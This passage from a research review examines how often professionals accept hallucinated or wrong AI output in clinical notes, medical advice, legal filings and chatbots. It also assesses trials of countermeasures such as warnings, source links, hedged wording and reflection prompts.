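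Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. In 362 consultations, clinicians kept a risky plan although the model had given them useful guidance. They may have lost confidence in the tool, as staff interviewed in a related study said they did when it recommended drugs or tests that their clinics didn't have. Bad advice may therefore also have done harm by making clinicians ignore later good advice.

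Few of the problems were invented facts. The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 consultations (3.4%), and several were misread abbreviations. In one, the model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". The harmful advice more often involved an unsuitable medicine or omitted a serious diagnosis.

These error rates are more realistic than those in the planted-error trials with physicians, but the study had no comparison group of consultations without the tool. Clinicians may have asked for help with their harder cases, and some might have corrected their plans on a second look without advice. The safety ratings also depended on judgement, and one reviewer contributed ten of the 37 cases of harmful advice rated most serious.

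### Notes and messages that clinicians review

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes for a clinician to approve. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026) reviews 57 studies of this and related technology. The reported rates suggest that about 1.5% of sentences in drafted notes are hallucinated, and that the notes omit the clinically relevant content of about 3.5% of transcript sentences. Reviewers judged 44% of the hallucinated sentences and 17% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

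At those rates, 100 notes of 40 sentences each would contain about 59 hallucinated sentences, 26 of them serious. The rates measure the model's errors before a clinician reads the draft, not the quality of the final record.

Human review of clinical notes dictated with speech recognition software reduced the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, or about one note in 13. This result may not apply to notes that a language model writes, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a hallucinated sentence can read well.

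Omissions may be especially hard to catch, as with the topics missing from the list that GPT-4 gave to policy experts.

Notes written without AI are an imperfect standard. In one study, half of the patient problems nurses discussed aloud were missing from the written record. An AI scribe could therefore add hallucinations and still produce a more complete record than a busy clinician. Clinicians who wrote their own notes tended to omit more than AI did but hallucinated less. Which is better for patients depends on how serious the errors are and how many remain after review.

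Clinicians are often selective about AI-drafted replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several based on live medical records. In three of those, staff initially used 12% to 20% of GPT-4's drafts. In one, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The doctors in Chen and colleagues' experiment kept far more, but they were asked to edit each draft, whereas clinicians at work can ignore it and write their own reply. Low use limits how many errors reach patients, but the usage rates don't show how many errors remain in the drafts that staff do use.

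### Court filings and a chatbot's promise

Court cases can provide clearer proof of where an error came from, because lawyers may have to explain their mistakes to a judge. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Rao and colleagues cite, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief included fake cases generated by ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading law firm, acknowledged that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing.

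Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented authorities. The courts treated these citations as failures to check the work and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. Anyone with access to the right database can look up a legal citation, as they can a scientific one, so the lawyers could have found the errors but evidently didn't check well enough.

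*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a customer who relied on misleading information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The correct rules appeared elsewhere on the airline's website. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. The misleading information affected a decision by a customer who had good reason to think it came from the airline itself.

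These cases prove that false output can pass through professional work and affect decisions, but they don't show how often this happens. An invented citation in a court filing becomes known only if a judge, an opponent or the lawyer who filed it notices, and many wrong answers from customer-service chatbots never lead to a legal claim. A rise in known cases in a given year could mean that lawyers are making more errors or that judges are checking more citations. Measuring the error rate in filings would require checking a random sample, including filings that nobody has challenged.

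### What people report about AI drafts at work

Surveys can reveal errors in private documents that outsiders cannot audit. In a study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues gave 162 clinicians and other health staff access to GPT-4's draft replies and surveyed 73 of them. Respondents cited inaccurate content, irrelevant material and an unsuitable tone as barriers to using the drafts, but they also reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion than before.

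Computer records showed no change in the time users spent reading messages and writing replies. In a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. People may find it less tiring to start from a draft even when it isn't faster, so their reports of a lighter workload could be accurate. But if a survey covers only whether AI saves time, its results could be wrong.

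In the largest survey of AI scribes that O'Kane and colleagues describe, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after their employers introduced the scribes. Most such studies had no comparison group, so other changes at work could explain part of the improvement. In several studies, users still worried about uneven quality, longer notes and the need to proofread.

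Self-reports are even weaker evidence about hallucinations. People can report only the errors they noticed, so someone who checks carefully may report more than a colleague who approves every draft. The survey of researchers who use crowd workers had the same limitation. People who answer surveys may also have stronger opinions about AI than those who don't. Researchers could compare clinicians' answers about time with computer logs, but they would have to check the finished notes against recordings of the consultations to find the errors clinicians missed.

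## Trials of warnings, citations and forced reflection

Trials of warnings, citations and forced reflection provide evidence about why people follow wrong output, as well as how to prevent it. A step that makes people stop and think should improve their work if they accept hallucinations because they aren't paying attention, while links to sources should help more if they accept them because checking takes too long.

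A countermeasure that reduces the use of wrong output may reduce the use of correct output too, as writing first may have done in the IBM experiment. It can also be so slow or annoying that people would turn it off.

### General warnings

The simplest countermeasure is an on-screen warning. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for three written cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis. Students switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

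The trial is less conclusive than its title. The estimate of the warning's effect is so imprecise that the true switching rate with a warning could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The warning also had little reliance to reduce, since the students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier research. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

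An older experiment found a clearer effect on what people believe. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people each rate the accuracy of 18 answers to general questions. Six answers were true. The researchers had prompted GPT-3.5 to add a subtle falsehood to another six and a glaring one to the rest. In one example, the true colour was white, the subtle falsehood was pale violet and the glaring one was neon green.

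About half of the participants saw a note with every answer warning that the answer might contain inaccurate information. They recognised 32% of the subtle falsehoods, compared with 25% for people without the note, and 57% of the glaring ones, compared with 48%. Their ratings of the true answers did not fall, so the warning made them slightly better at telling true from false. But they were no less willing to "like" or share false answers.

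The participants had no decisions to make, and the researchers repeatedly asked them how accurate the answers were, which makes people think about accuracy whether or not they see a warning. Someone who wants to finish a report may pay less attention to the same warning. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with a simulated diagnostic AI, for instance, people who had read a warning followed the AI's errors almost as often as people who had not.

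### Resisting bad advice at the expense of good advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three countermeasures and scored good and bad advice separately. They gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. The workers answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

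One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw it with a disclaimer with instructions to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted. The last group saw the advice without the answer and had to work it out from the reasoning, which for the jars meant doing the final step of a calculation.

| Form of the advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
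| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

These figures cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. "Bad" advice means any advice that would not have improved that answer, so the category is broader than the one used for RSR, which covers only people whose first answer was right. For the jars, the table counts any move towards the advice as following it.

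Leaving out the answer had the largest effects on the jar estimates. People resisted bad advice 28 percentage points more often, but they also followed good advice 24 points less often. If every wrong decision about whether to follow the advice is equally bad, the harm outweighs the benefit once more than about 54% of the advice is good. With advice that was good 90% of the time, people would make about 19 more wrong decisions per hundred than if they had seen the answer. This assumes that they would behave the same way with a more accurate adviser, but it shows how a countermeasure can look useful in an experiment full of bad advice and still harm users of a good model.

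On the logic questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting both clearly helped people resist bad advice. People also followed less of the good advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Neither countermeasure clearly changed how many of these questions people finally got right.

The disclaimer was the only countermeasure that improved both figures on the logic questions, and it added very little reading time. But the evidence for it is thin. Bo and colleagues combined the two figures into a ratio, which the disclaimer raised with a p-value of 0.04. They made 36 such comparisons, and about two should fall below 0.05 by chance. The disclaimer did not clearly improve the same ratio on the jar estimates. Each worker also saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a message that never changes.

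The other two countermeasures, highlighting and making people work out the answer, slowed people down. In the jar task, people who had to work out the answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the first answer, as people who saw the advice unchanged. Yet neither group became clearly better at telling good advice from bad, which suggests that inattention was not the main problem. All three countermeasures made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them think it was less accurate.

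### Highlighting doubtful words

Highlighting relies on the probability that a model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, as it generates text. Bo and colleagues marked words and pieces with a probability below about 37% in red and those between about 37% and 61% in pink. They did not tell participants how the software selected the text to mark.

These probabilities apply to words, but a reader needs to know which claims are doubtful. A model may split its probability between "roughly" and "about" yet assign a high probability to the number that follows. It may also assign a high probability to a false name because the name fits the sentence well. A reader who trusts the colours could check the wrong word and miss the error. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's uncertainty is still harder to compute reliably than that of older predictive systems.

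Highlighting may work better for some tasks than for logic puzzles. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose a car using a search tool that sometimes gave wrong details about the cars. A buyer can look up a highlighted fuel-economy figure in a minute, which isn't possible with a highlighted step in an argument.

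Participants in the car experiment were more satisfied with the language model than with conventional search, even when they made worse decisions with it. People's opinions of a tool are therefore a poor measure of how well it protects them, though companies may give those opinions a lot of weight when choosing what to put in their products.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two features that chatbots already have, explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and only some included an explanation or links. The researchers had prepared all of this material in advance with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity.

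Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely more on right answers, though less than explanations did, and made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources were therefore better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Warnings and missing answers usually don't help people do this.

Links make checking easier, so this result supports the theory that people accept wrong output because checking it takes effort. But links can also reassure people who never open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on the links.

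In the dermatology study, doctors who read passages that seemed to support a wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct one. That result is compatible with this finding, because a source can expose an error only if it contradicts the answer or plainly fails to support it.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, a chatbot might say that Tokyo has hosted more Summer Olympics than Paris, then list three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. In a preliminary study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT treated such contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable.

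The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on sources. The contradictions arose naturally and appeared in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Contradictions could also stop protecting users as models improve, if the remaining errors come with consistent explanations.

Users seemed to like both explanations and sources. With either or both, they felt more confident in their answers, thought the response was better justified and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. These reactions are all undesirable when the answer is wrong and the explanation is persuasive.

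### Wording that admits uncertainty

A model's answers can also express uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this on 404 people who answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. Some saw answers with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", and others saw an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but...".

The first-person phrases made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their accuracy rose. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer wrong answers, though still some. The impersonal phrases had weaker effects that could be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the first person works better, because the difference between the two wordings could also be due to chance.

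*Relying on the Unreliable* compared many more phrases. Participants in that experiment decided whether to accept a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often they accepted it:

| Phrase before the answer | Accepted the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
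| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the range is very wide, which implies that people read a model's tone closely, since inattentive readers would have responded much the same to every phrase. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' argument that users mistake a confident style for reliability.

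Such wording is useful only if wrong answers are more likely to carry it than right ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Six of its ten wrong answers and nine of its right ones begin with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and the rest begin with "I'm completely sure it's". At the acceptance rates above, people would accept about four wrong answers instead of nine, but also about eight fewer right ones. People who can look up the answers they reject lose only time, while those with nothing else to consult also lose correct information.

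Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. This is meant to give users information about each answer, whereas hedging every answer only adds another general warning.

### Descriptions of where a system fails

Users could learn in advance which kinds of answers to distrust, instead of reacting to each answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of an AI's behaviour, including where it tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, people with the descriptions became better at catching errors and at relying on the AI appropriately.

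A clinic could, for example, tell its staff that a model often misreads local abbreviations. Staff would then know to check the abbreviations and could read the rest of the advice as usual, whereas a general warning gives them no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students became harder to mislead after feedback exposed an assistant's errors, but only once they had seen several. Describing a model's common errors could give users similar knowledge before anyone makes a mistake.

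The information probably has to be specific. The consultants who received a short introduction to prompting were still misled on the task that GPT-4 handled badly. Someone also has to find the error pattern before describing it, and update the description when a new model replaces the old one. The description would not help users catch a hallucination that follows no known pattern.

Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising but think the evidence for it is limited. None of the studies they review compares error-prone topics with safer ones in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether users become more careful only where they should or start to distrust the whole system.

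### Questions that make people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions came to AI research from medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or name an alternative before accepting one. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested them on people making nutrition decisions with an AI's suggestions. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking are more likely to overrely.

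Ghosh and colleagues tested lighter forcing functions on longer tasks. Many AI tools write a plan before they produce a draft, and a mistake in the plan can spoil the draft. The researchers had 214 people review a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which was repeated in the draft.

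Participants rated how ready the output was, then answered questions about the plan, rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The questions differed between groups:

- **Assumptions:** participants chose a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- **What if:** they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered both kinds of question.
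- **Control:** they only clicked a button to proceed.

The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither group differed clearly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance, but the results are weaker evidence for that than for the assumptions question working better than the what-if question. The what-if question may have made people worse at catching errors.

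A statistical model in the paper's appendix seems to contradict the main results. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, but the assumptions group was the most accurate in the main results. The model also gives higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors than on tasks without them, which is the reverse of the main results. The most likely explanation is that the model counts mistakes as successes.

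Reversing the appendix figures gives 67% for the assumptions group, 48% for the control group and 42% for the what-if group, the same order as in the main results. The assumptions question would then have a large benefit over no question. But the appendix contains two tests of the difference between the assumptions and control groups, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.33, so the size of any benefit is uncertain.

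The questions did not seem to make people reject good work. The assumptions group wrongly rejected the fewest sound drafts and the control group the most, though these differences could be due to chance. Overall mental effort was similar in all four groups. If the benefit is real, the questions avoid the usual trade-off of forcing functions, perhaps because they direct people to a specific weakness instead of making the AI's answer harder to get.

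People's preferences were again a poor guide to what worked. The group that answered both kinds of question gave them the highest helpfulness ratings but did not clearly catch more errors than the control group. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

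The control group also had to reflect somewhat on the draft, because everyone rated it before the questions appeared. Someone who would otherwise have sent the draft straight to a client might benefit more from the questions than these participants did.

### From choosing an answer to writing one

Forcing functions reduced overreliance in the nutrition experiment, but none of the three tested in the small IBM experiment clearly reduced the harm from hallucinated suggestions. Forcing functions probably help less when users are writing than when they are making choices.

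Rejecting a wrong answer helps much more when there are few alternatives. Someone who rejects the wrong one of two options is left with the right one, but someone who rejects a wrong answer to a five-option LSAT question and guesses among the rest has a 25% chance of being right. A person who rejects a false paragraph has no list to choose from. Even if they paused before reading the AI's text, they still have to find the right information and write it up.

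The IBM workers also had little overreliance to reduce, because they already rejected most of the hallucinated text. Even if they had rejected all of it, and their replacement answers had been as good as their other answers on tasks with hallucinated suggestions, at least half of the quality gap between those tasks and tasks with accurate suggestions would have remained. If inattention had caused most of that gap, far more workers should have copied the false text.

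Making writers answer first may not keep the AI's error from the reader, because they can also add its wrong answer to their own right one, as in the IBM task about hotel bookings.

A forcing function for writing may need to help workers find the right information as well as doubt the wrong information. It could require the worker to select the sentence in the document that supports each claim, and to delete any claim that has none. This would combine forced reflection with the easier checking that sources provide. But it would take time, and a worker in a hurry could select a sentence that is on the same topic as the claim but doesn't support it.

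Ghosh and colleagues' experiment resembles this kind of work more than a quiz does, but their participants commented on drafts without rewriting them. Better comments may not lead to better documents, because a person can spot a missing step and still fill it in badly.
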